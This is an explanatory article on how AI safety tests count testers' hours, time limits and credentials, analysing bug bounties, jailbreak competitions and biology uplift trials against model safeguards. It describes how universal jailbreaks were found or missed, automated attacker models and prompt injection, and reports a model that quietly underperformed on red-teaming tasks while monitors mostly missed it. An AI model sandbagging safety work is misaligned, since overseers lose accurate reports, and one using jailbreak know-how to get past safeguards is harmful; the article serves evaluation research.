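# Expert hours, time limits and credentials as evidence in AI red-teaming and uplift studies

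## Why do AI safety tests report hours and credentials?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test new models for dangerous uses before releasing them. Their main concerns include help with biological weapons and with breaking into computer networks. Some of the tests are automated question sets. In the rest, people try to get past a model's protections, or attempt a difficult task with the model's help while researchers record how far they get. Developers publish the results in documents called system cards or model reports, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publish their own results.

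These results often come with details about the people who took part, for example that the testers spent 1,000 hours on their attacks, that the participants worked for eight weeks, or that the experts held doctorates. The results are hard to interpret without these details, even though they don't measure the model itself, especially when the testers found nothing.

### Red-teaming

A red team is a group of people whom a developer or institute asks or pays to find and measure a system's weaknesses by attacking it. With language models, the target is usually the safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, and many add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a conversation and block it if it becomes dangerous. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A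 universal jailbreak works for all or most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute's testers attacked the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the first system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours of expert work and a new jailbreak. Both attacks succeeded, so reporting success alone would not have shown that the second system took about 40 times as much expert time to break.

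### Uplift trials

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as internet search. Uplift trials measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who do not, often assigning them to the two groups at random.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest uplift studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6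 percent).

Switching off the classifiers makes sense in an uplift trial, which measures how much a person would gain from the model if its safeguards failed or did not exist. Red teams, by contrast, test whether the safeguards hold.

A test's result depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI spent two weeks refining the instructions, tools and surrounding software of a leading model, and the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, even though the underlying model hadn't changed. In an uplift trial, the participants do much of this work themselves, and they may not be good at it.

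### When testers find nothing

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and extra safeguards to block their misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a public competition in which outsiders tried to break those safeguards for a reward. They made about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimated took roughly 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks worked on single tasks, both among the simpler ones in the set.

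Either the safeguards are strong, or the testers did too little because they had too few hours, the wrong skills or poor tools. Anthropic itself listed some of the testers' handicaps. Participants could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. They also attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards.

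Another possibility is that the model was too weak to do what the attackers wanted. Anthropic addressed this in advance by choosing tasks that earlier models could usually complete. Not every developer takes this precaution, or at least not every document shows it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or a failure to test the safeguards hard enough.

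A second test in the same system card shows how much results depend on who does the testing. AISI's red team tested the real Fable 5 safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task from the model, but not reliably a whole task. This is consistent with the competition, since AISI had not reported a universal jailbreak either. But a reader who knew only about the 1,000 hours would hardly have expected a few hours to yield anything. AISI warned that its testing window was compressed and its methods needed adapting, so its hours can't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

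How much a clean test result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the testers were to find a serious weakness if one existed. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a weakness exists. If the testers would find it nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If they would find it only one time in ten, the same result lowers it to only about 47 percent.

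The power of an uplift trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, which statisticians can estimate. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The near-equal completion rates are therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a fairly large one.

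A red team rarely has the numbers for such a calculation, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks exist or how likely a given tester is to find one. Hours and qualifications are a rough substitute for the missing probability, but they do affect the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that results change with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack. It adds that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

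Catastrophic misuse of AI is too rare for experience to show whether safeguards work, as it eventually would for most products. A bank that misjudges its fraud controls finds out from its losses. But a year without an AI-assisted epidemic could mean either that the safeguards are strong or that they are weak and no capable attacker has tried them.

Evidence that emerges after a release is more limited and open to dispute. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It added that full robustness is probably impossible for any model, and that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of June 30. SecurityWeek's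 *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a separate jailbreak shortly after launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Anthropic later wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The value of that statement depends on how hard anyone had looked.

### Three records of effort

The broadest measure of testing effort is total person-hours. A person-hour is one hour of work by one person, so 100 person-hours may be one person working for 100 hours or 100 people working for one. At best, a large total shows that many people tried many different ideas and would probably have found an easy weakness. It cannot show that the search was complete. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and a later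 public demonstration of an updated version of the system, in which participants spent about 3,700 hours and did find one.

For some purposes, hours per person are more informative than total hours. Some attacks and most laboratory skills build on earlier attempts, and a hundred people who each stop after an hour may all stop at the same obstacle. A record of long individual effort can show that somebody had the chance to get past it. A trial cannot detect anything that takes longer than its time limit, which is the longest a participant may work on a task or in the study. Hong and colleagues scheduled 156 hours for each participant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 13 hours for the longest of its computer-based tasks. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people may learn very different amounts from an AI over days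 than over weeks or months, and that developers cannot always fit in a long study before a release.

Testers' qualifications can show that they were able to recognise a dangerous answer or find a weakness that an amateur would miss. The first ability takes domain expertise, which is knowledge of the hazardous field, such as virology or network intrusion. The second takes evasion skill, which is the ability to get past a model's safeguards. People with one do not always have the other. Anthropic scores the two separately in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may be easy to carry out yet give little help to a trained hacker, or hard to carry out and give a great deal. A doctorate in virology is therefore good evidence that someone can judge a model's answers, but not that they can get past its classifiers.

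Qualifications are also used to set an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. AISI compares models with people who hold doctorates in biology or chemistry, or have equivalent professional experience. These experts scored 38 percent on its biology questions and 48 percent on its chemistry questions. Uplift trials often recruit people who lack qualifications, because the worry is how much a model could help a beginner. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Such volunteers may not resemble real attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that a truly representative sample is probably impossible, and recommends recording each participant's background in as much detail as ethics rules allow.

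### Errors in both directions

In red-teaming, too little effort usually makes a model look safer than it is. The attacker developers have in mind will work for weeks or longer toward a harmful aim, while hired testers often have reason to stop sooner. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind the bug bounty, acknowledges that testers received their payouts once they had drawn out half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and that with better incentives they might have found stronger attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the red team extra advantages because a bad actor might put in much more effort. The size of the advantage is a guess, and too large an advantage could make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

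Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so a problem in either group can distort the result. In the AI-assisted group, participants may not use the model well. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models had about four times the odds of answering correctly as novices with only the internet, and accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 percent. On many of the tests, however, the models did better alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, they scored 0.492 alone and 0.253 when a novice used them. The participants left much of the available help unused, so the trial probably understated what a more skilful user could get. Hong and colleagues suspected something similar in their laboratory trial, where 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But heavier users in that trial did no better than lighter ones on the one task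 the researchers could check, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped.

A comparison group that gives up early has the opposite effect, making the AI group look better than it should and the model look more dangerous. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. The researchers reasonably cite this as grounds to trust that nobody in the internet group secretly used AI, but it also gave that group little reason to persist with a hard question. They also report that novices with models beat expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, 0.277 to 0.222, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

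Hong and colleagues' trial is less open to this objection. They paid a bonus for completing the study, and both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout. The risk was that people in the internet group would use AI after hours, making the groups more alike and hiding some of the uplift. Four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

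## How are red-teaming hours counted?

Hong and colleagues scheduled their participants' laboratory sessions, so they knew roughly how long each person had worked. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. These red-teamers choose their own hours, and the developer sees only the messages they send to the model. A figure such as "over 3,000 hours of red-teaming" is therefore an estimate, and two reasonable methods can give very different totals for the same work.

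Anthropic's first bug bounty for universal jailbreaks is the best documented case, because the researchers published their method along with the result.

### The first bug bounty

The bounty opened on 8 August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), and ran through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* described the goal as finding universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported the results in January 2025.

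Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Its model Claude 3 Opus scored most applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited those with the highest scores. Most of them said they had jailbroken language models before, and some hunted bugs full time.

The researchers counted 183 people, fewer than half of those invited, as active. Each had sent the model at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. This rule excludes people who signed up and never really tried, but a tester could probably meet it in an afternoon.

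The testers had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. The researchers gave the testers help that a real attacker would not get. They described how the system worked and, for most of the programme, told the testers which answers had passed and let them try once more.

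The testers submitted 113 reports. The researchers excluded 28 as inapplicable, off the subject or replaced by a later version, and analysed the other 85. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of an unprotected model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The researchers also concluded that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the automated grading rather than the safeguards.

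The system that withstood this testing was a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and a classifier that blocks so much is presumably harder to get past. Anthropic's researchers later built versions that refused far fewer harmless requests, but the bounty's testers never attacked those versions, so their hours are only indirect evidence of how well they resist attack.

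### From logs to hours

The researchers estimated the testers' effort from usage logs, which record when each person sent a query. They divided time into equal intervals, called buckets, and treated a tester as active in any bucket with at least one query. They then multiplied the number of active buckets by the bucket length.

The bucket length greatly affects the total. Suppose a tester sends queries at 9:02, 9:04, 9:31 and 10:20. With five-minute buckets that start on the hour, the first two queries share a bucket and the others have one each, so the tester gets credit for 15 minutes. With thirty-minute buckets, there are also three active buckets, but they add up to 90 minutes, which is longer than the 78 minutes between the first query and the last.

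Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, used different rules for the logs of Crucible, a public platform where people practise attacks on language models. They grouped queries to the same challenge into one session if they were no more than five minutes apart, and dropped sessions shorter than a second. They designed this rule to sort activity, and it would be a poor measure of hours. It would give the imaginary tester two minutes, because the queries at 9:31 and 10:20 are each too far from any other query to add time. They measured the time needed to solve a challenge from a user's first query to the successful one, including all breaks, so if a user stopped for the night and solved it the next day, the night would count.

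| Counting rule | Time credited for the same four queries |
|---|---|
| Sessions split at gaps of more than five minutes | 2 minutes |
| Five-minute buckets | 15 minutes |
| First query to last query | 78 minutes |
| Thirty-minute buckets | 90 minutes |

The example is extreme because the queries are so far apart. The four rules would produce similar hour counts for someone who types steadily all morning.

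Anthropic's researchers chose the bucket length by fitting it to testers' own reports of their hours. During the programme, they paid 69 testers $50 each to report how many hours they had worked so far, and told them that the payment did not depend on the answer. The researchers then found the bucket length that brought the total from these testers' logs closest to the total the testers had reported, and applied it to the logs of the whole programme. As an invented example, if the 69 testers had reported 1,000 hours in total, and their logs gave 600 hours with ten-minute buckets and 1,400 with thirty-minute ones, the best length would be somewhere between ten and thirty minutes. An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* shows the chosen length only in a graph, so an outsider checking the arithmetic has to read it off the plot.

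A different group of 69 people might have produced a different length. The researchers measured this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 100,000 new samples at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and looked at how much the total varied.

The researchers also checked whether the resulting range was wide enough. They randomly split the survey respondents into groups of 45 and 24, fitted the bucket length on the larger group, and used it to predict the hours of the smaller one. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits. An ordinary 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of the bootstrap results, but to capture the reported hours in 90 percent of the splits, the researchers could leave out only the lowest and highest 0.05 percent. The ordinary interval would have made the estimate look much more precise than it was, perhaps because people work too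 differently for a single bucket length to suit them all.

The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is cautious. But the interval only reflects uncertainty about what the other testers would have reported if asked. It does not account for testers overstating their hours, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the estimate. If the mean is otherwise right, testers would have had to overstate their hours by more than half for the real total to be below 3,000. If the lower end is right, an overstatement of about 8 percent would be enough.

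The total averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 active testers over two months, or some three hours a week. Probably few of them worked that amount, because effort on such platforms tends to be very uneven. On Crucible, half the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts.

### What the logs leave out and what they add

Logs don't record the time a tester spends thinking, reading, writing a program or trying an idea on another model. The survey partly corrects for this. If testers included such time in their reported hours, the fitted bucket is longer, and each logged query accounts for some of the unlogged work around it. But the same bucket length applies to everyone, so the method undercounts the hours of a person who plans for a whole evening and then sends one query, and overcounts those of a person who sends a quick query every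 half hour while doing something else. These errors cancel out only if the people who answered the survey worked much like those who did not.

The January 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* used the same general method with five-minute buckets and counted 1,736 hours for the last system it tested. Its testers also reported how long they spent developing each jailbreak they submitted. Those reports are a better record of preparation, but they cover only the attacks that testers chose to submit. The 1,736 hours should not be compared directly with the earlier 4,720. If the bucket length fitted in 2024 was longer than five minutes, part of the difference comes from the change in bucket length.

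The follow-up's 1,736 hours included about 198,000 attempts, or roughly one every 32 seconds. The public competition against Claude Fable 5's safeguards had nearly the same pace, one attempt every 36 seconds, although its participants could not connect their own programs. Few people can read a long answer, think about it and write a new attack in half a minute, hour after hour. Some testers in the follow-up may have used scripts, but both estimates of hours probably leave out a good deal of thinking time.

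Logs can also make the total too high. A single query fills a whole bucket, even if the tester then stops working. Some testers may also use their free access to a capable model for their own work. To address this, the follow-up study counted queries only from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, on the assumption that anyone seriously attacking the safeguards would be refused fairly often. The researchers later replaced the testers' credits with access to one specific version of the model, partly to prevent misuse.

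The total also depends on whose time the developer includes. The 3,700 hours of the public demonstration in February 2025 cover only the 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions. A footnote in Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 13,960 people tried, for a total of more than 10,000 hours. Both totals are legitimate, but the larger one includes more than 13,000 people who spent about half an hour each and got nowhere, and their time is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. The smaller one selects people by their success, so it would leave out a skilled tester who failed at the first question.

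Hours from successive programmes are not fully independent either. In May 2025, Anthropic started its second bug bounty with researchers from the first, then accepted new applicants (Anthropic, 2025). Returning testers already knew which ideas had failed, so their hours were probably worth more than a newcomer's. But they may also repeat their favourite ideas, and two programmes that share many testers try a narrower range of ideas than two with different testers.

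Asking people for their hours avoids some of these problems, but people can misremember their hours or exaggerate them to seem hard-working. Even financial auditors, who record their time as part of the job, sometimes misreport it.

### Queries, reports, tokens and money

Counting queries requires no assumptions about what testers did between them. The follow-up's main measure was the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, because the systems it compared had received different amounts of testing. But this measure treats all queries alike. If a script sends 100,000 minor variations of a failed attack, the rate falls and the safeguards look stronger, although nobody has tried anything new.

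Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions, avoids this by running its own attacks against each model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. For requests for help with chemical weapons, this was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. These figures are useful for comparing models, but less useful for judging what happens when one person spends a month on a single model and learns from each refusal.

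Reports are even easier to count, but their number depends on the rewards as much as on the effort. The first bounty's 113 reports came from at most 113 people, so at least 70 of the 183 active testers never submitted one. The total includes their hours, but the reports don't show what they tried, which may have included good ideas that failed.

Tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, measure the volume of an attack. A token count reflects whether a query is one line or as long as a book. It is also a fair guide to an automated attacker's computing costs, but a poor measure of human effort, because a tester can paste in a hundred pages in a second and spend a day on one sentence.

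An estimate in dollars can combine the labour and computing an attack requires. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably, testing all four under the same conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A dollar figure gives readers a better idea of who could afford an attack than a number of hours does. However, the cost will change as computing gets cheaper and attack methods spread, and for a model whose safeguards held, the test gives at most a lower limit on the cost.

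Testers' pay is a separate measure from their hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is far less than an experienced security consultant charges. Most of the money presumably went to a minority of the testers. The top reward rose to $25,000 in the second bounty and later to $35,000, but the amount on offer does not show how hard anyone tried.

### What automation does to an hour

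All these conversions become harder when testers use software to write and send their attacks. To check for this in the first bounty, the researchers removed queries that arrived more than one and a half times as fast as the fastest manual testing. This changed the mean estimate by less than 150 hours, or about 3 percent. The check would have missed a script that ran at human speed.

Counting time in five-minute buckets can overcount or undercount automated work. If a script sends one query every five minutes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., it fills 96 buckets, and its owner gets credit for eight hours of work despite being asleep. A thousand automated queries sent within one bucket count as five minutes.

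In the Crucible data, which run from February 2024 to March 2025, Mulla and colleagues found that automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it in 69.5 percent of cases, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand. Successful manual solves were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6, but the researchers warn against reading too much into this because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve by hand in two minutes. People used automation mostly for the harder challenges, which makes its higher success rate more impressive, although the users who could write such programs may also have been more skilled.

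It is not easy to tell from a log whether a person or a program was at work. When Mulla and colleagues used two language models to classify the sessions that looked suspicious, one labelled 580 as automated and the other labelled 881.

In those years automation mostly meant a person with a script, but by 2026 the attacker could be a capable AI model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models because existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. In OpenAI's tests it succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). The scenarios involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read, so the result may not carry over to biology or hacking safeguards. The percentages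 also don't show how many human hours an hour of GPT-Red would replace. But they suggest that a thousand hours of unaided human testing is a weaker test of a model's safeguards than it was in 2024, when attackers had no such tools. In the 2026 follow-up, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for a system that bounty participants had not fully broken.

One person can now supervise many attacking programs at once. If a tester spends an hour directing fifty copies of a model, that could fairly count as one person-hour or fifty machine-hours, and neither figure means much without the other. Two testers with the same person-hours may try vastly different numbers of attacks, depending on which model they use and how much computing they can pay for.

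Machine-hours do not guarantee effort either. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that an OpenAI model had underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. A log of that work would still have recorded the model's full running time. Before counting such hours as evidence, evaluators would have to check how well the attacking model performs against safeguards with known weaknesses.

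## What does it show when testers break in, or fail to?

Suppose a developer has counted the hours properly and nobody broke in. The simplest interpretation assumes that every hour of testing has the same small chance of producing a break, no matter who is testing or what they have already tried. If r is the average number of breaks per hour, the probability of no break in T hours is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. This probability falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. So after T hours without a break, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/T, meaning that at any higher rate, the chance of seeing no breaks would have been less than 5 percent.

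Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 hours without a break, it gives an upper limit of one break per 1,000 hours. At that rate, someone who works for 500 hours has a 39 percent chance of breaking in.

| Record without a universal jailbreak | Hours | Upper limit on the rate | Chance for someone who works 100 hours | Chance for someone who works 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition on Claude Fable 5 | 1,000 | 1 per 333 hours | 26% | 78% |
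| Last system in Anthropic's 2026 follow-up | 1,736 | 1 per 579 hours | 16% | 58% |
| First bounty, as Anthropic summarised it | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 10% | 39% |
| First bounty, mean estimate | 4,720 | 1 per 1,573 hours | 6% | 27% |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate could be zero. But further testing lowers the limits only slowly. To bring the upper limit on the 500-hour attacker's chance of success below 1 percent, testers would have to work about 150,000 hours without breaking in, which is 75 people working full time for a year.

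FAR.AI used the same rule to estimate what it costs to break a model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind the estimates, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined publicly known jailbreak methods at random and tested the combinations on four models. No combination was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated the cost as if there had been three successes, which gave a lower limit of $14,200 for each of the two models.

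That limit applies only to an attacker who searches the way the testers did. They left out methods that adapt to a model's responses and tried only a sample of more than 100 million possible combinations. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted the testers' attacks. FAR.AI warns in its own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that its clean results are "not a certificate of safety".

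### When testers differ in skill

Attempts are clearly not all alike. Of 1,000 random combinations, Timm and colleagues found 63 that were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose 500 combinations from the same building blocks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. An expert's choice was about 12 times as likely to succeed as a random one on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. On the other two models, neither random selection nor the experts found any combination that worked.

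Testers may differ even more than this. Suppose that one tester in 100 can break a system, needing 30 hours on average, and that the other 99 never will. A developer recruits 183 testers who each work for 26 hours, roughly the average in Anthropic's first bounty. A tester who can break the system has a 58 percent chance of doing so in that time, so a tester picked at random has a 0.58 percent chance. The chance that all 183 fail is 0.9942 to the power of 183, or about 34.5 percent.

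So about one such programme in three would end without a break-in, even though some people could break the system in less than a week of full-time work. In about half of those cases, no skilled tester signed up. In the rest, at least one did but ran out of time.

The rule of three is a poor guide here. After 4,720 hours without a break-in, it puts the chance that an attacker succeeds in 500 hours at no more than 27 percent. But in the example, an unskilled attacker has no chance, and a skilled one who works for 500 hours is almost certain to succeed. The limit does hold for an attacker picked at random, who would succeed about 1 percent of the time, but people who are good at jailbreaking are presumably more likely to try it.

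The one-in-100 figure is invented, and the real share may have been higher because Anthropic invited people who had scored well on its application form. If no tester breaks in, that is good evidence against a much higher share. If one tester in 20 had been able to break in after 30 hours on average, the chance of all 183 failing would have been only about 0.5 percent.

### Wide and deep searches

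In the first bounty, 183 people spent a total of 4,720 hours testing, so the programme collected many people's early ideas but can't have included much long individual work. At most 47 testers could have put in 100 hours each, or nine could have put in 500, even if everyone else had done nothing. The real numbers were surely lower, because everyone on the list had done at least some testing.

This matters if a jailbreak takes a long time to build. If any competent tester could build one after 100 hours of trying things and learning from the refusals, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours won't find it, but most of a group of 47 who each work the full 100 hours might. Both groups work about 4,700 hours in total.

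A deep search can miss rare skills. In the mixed-skill example, concentrating the hours on 24 people at about 200 hours each would have raised the chance of a clean record to about 79 percent, because the group would probably not have included anyone with the necessary skill. Many short efforts are good for finding a rare talent and a few long ones for finding a slow attack, but a developer doesn't know in advance which of these its safeguards are vulnerable to.

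Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's work with American and British government testers. Anthropic says that single evaluations are useful, but that sustained work let the testers build up expertise and uncover more complex vulnerabilities. The extra time was probably not the only reason, because the testers also had help that bounty participants usually lack, such as direct access to the classifiers' scores.

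### The February 2025 demonstration

Soon after the first bounty, Anthropic let the public attack a later version of the system for a week. The bounty's prototype had refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, but the reworked classifiers raised the model's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels.

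According to Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the contest, and four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Another winner's method was borderline because it involved feeding the model parts of the answer to the last question and changing the approach for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question but had no single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

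If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have had another clean record, covering about 2,600 hours if testers worked at a steady pace. The rule of three would have put the upper limit on the rate of breaks at about one per 900 hours.

The timing also fits poorly with a constant hourly chance of success. If every day had been equally likely to produce a winner, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been less than 1 percent. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, since nobody would have picked those two days in advance, but there are good reasons to expect late success. Participants had to work through the levels, and they could learn from each refusal. On the third day, Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all the levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the winners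 $55,000 in total.

The bounty on the prototype produced no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours, and the demonstration of the later version produced one in about 3,700. This difference doesn't show that the later version was weaker. If both versions had been equally hard to break per hour, and testers had found one universal jailbreak in total, it would have turned up in the demonstration 44 percent of the time. But the later version may well be easier to get past, because it refuses far fewer harmless requests.

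Anthropic describes two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them.

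Graders can also make mistakes that hide a success. In the demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent on one question. Most people ran the grader again, and Anthropic estimated that fixing the problem would have changed the outcome of only 0.26 percent of submissions.

Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human experts on 600 responses. The grader missed 58 of the 246 responses that the experts finally judged successful, including 20 of 60 in biology. An attack counted as universal only if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in a domain. If the grader missed a third of successes, a biology attack that always worked would score about 67 percent on average, below that threshold. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models, although developers also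 defend biology more heavily than other subjects. Some attacks could still pass the threshold, since the experts' combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3.

### Four later systems

Anthropic continued the bounties as it redesigned the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the follow-up paper from January 2026, compares four systems, each tested with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the eight.

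| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Finds that answered all eight questions | Time to discovery, as testers reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's messages and the model's answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 | 27 hours (mean of the 4 that answered all eight) |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 100 hours (the one that answered all eight) |
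| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 | 33 hours (mean of the high-risk finds) |
| Final version, which also uses signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 30 hours (the only high-risk find) |

Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The rate of finds falls from the first system to the last, and Anthropic describes the final version as "substantially more robust". The difference could still be luck. The first and last systems had 14 high-risk finds between them, and the last received 22 percent of their combined queries. If the two had been equally weak, each find would have had a 22 percent chance of coming from the last system, and the chance of one or none coming from it would have been about 15 percent. This is a one-sided p-value of 0.15, above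 the 0.05 threshold usually used for statistical significance.

Testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in the final version is even weaker evidence of improvement. They found four in the first system, but they also sent it three and a half times as many queries. If the two systems had been equally weak, testers would still have found all four in the first one about 37 percent of the time.

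The evidence for the redesign looks stronger if the three newer systems are pooled. All three use a classifier that reads the user's messages and the model's answers together. Testers made 8 high-risk finds in 993,000 queries to these systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, a difference with a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. But a reader could choose this grouping after seeing the results. All these calculations also treat finds as independent, and a single good tester may have submitted several of the 13. If so, the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

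The researchers also changed the test for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria, and raised the top reward. These changes probably made testers more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement. But the researchers also cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. A tester whose method worked on six of the eight had less reason to submit it, which would lower the count of high-risk finds without making the system stronger.

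### What an attacker gains from a break

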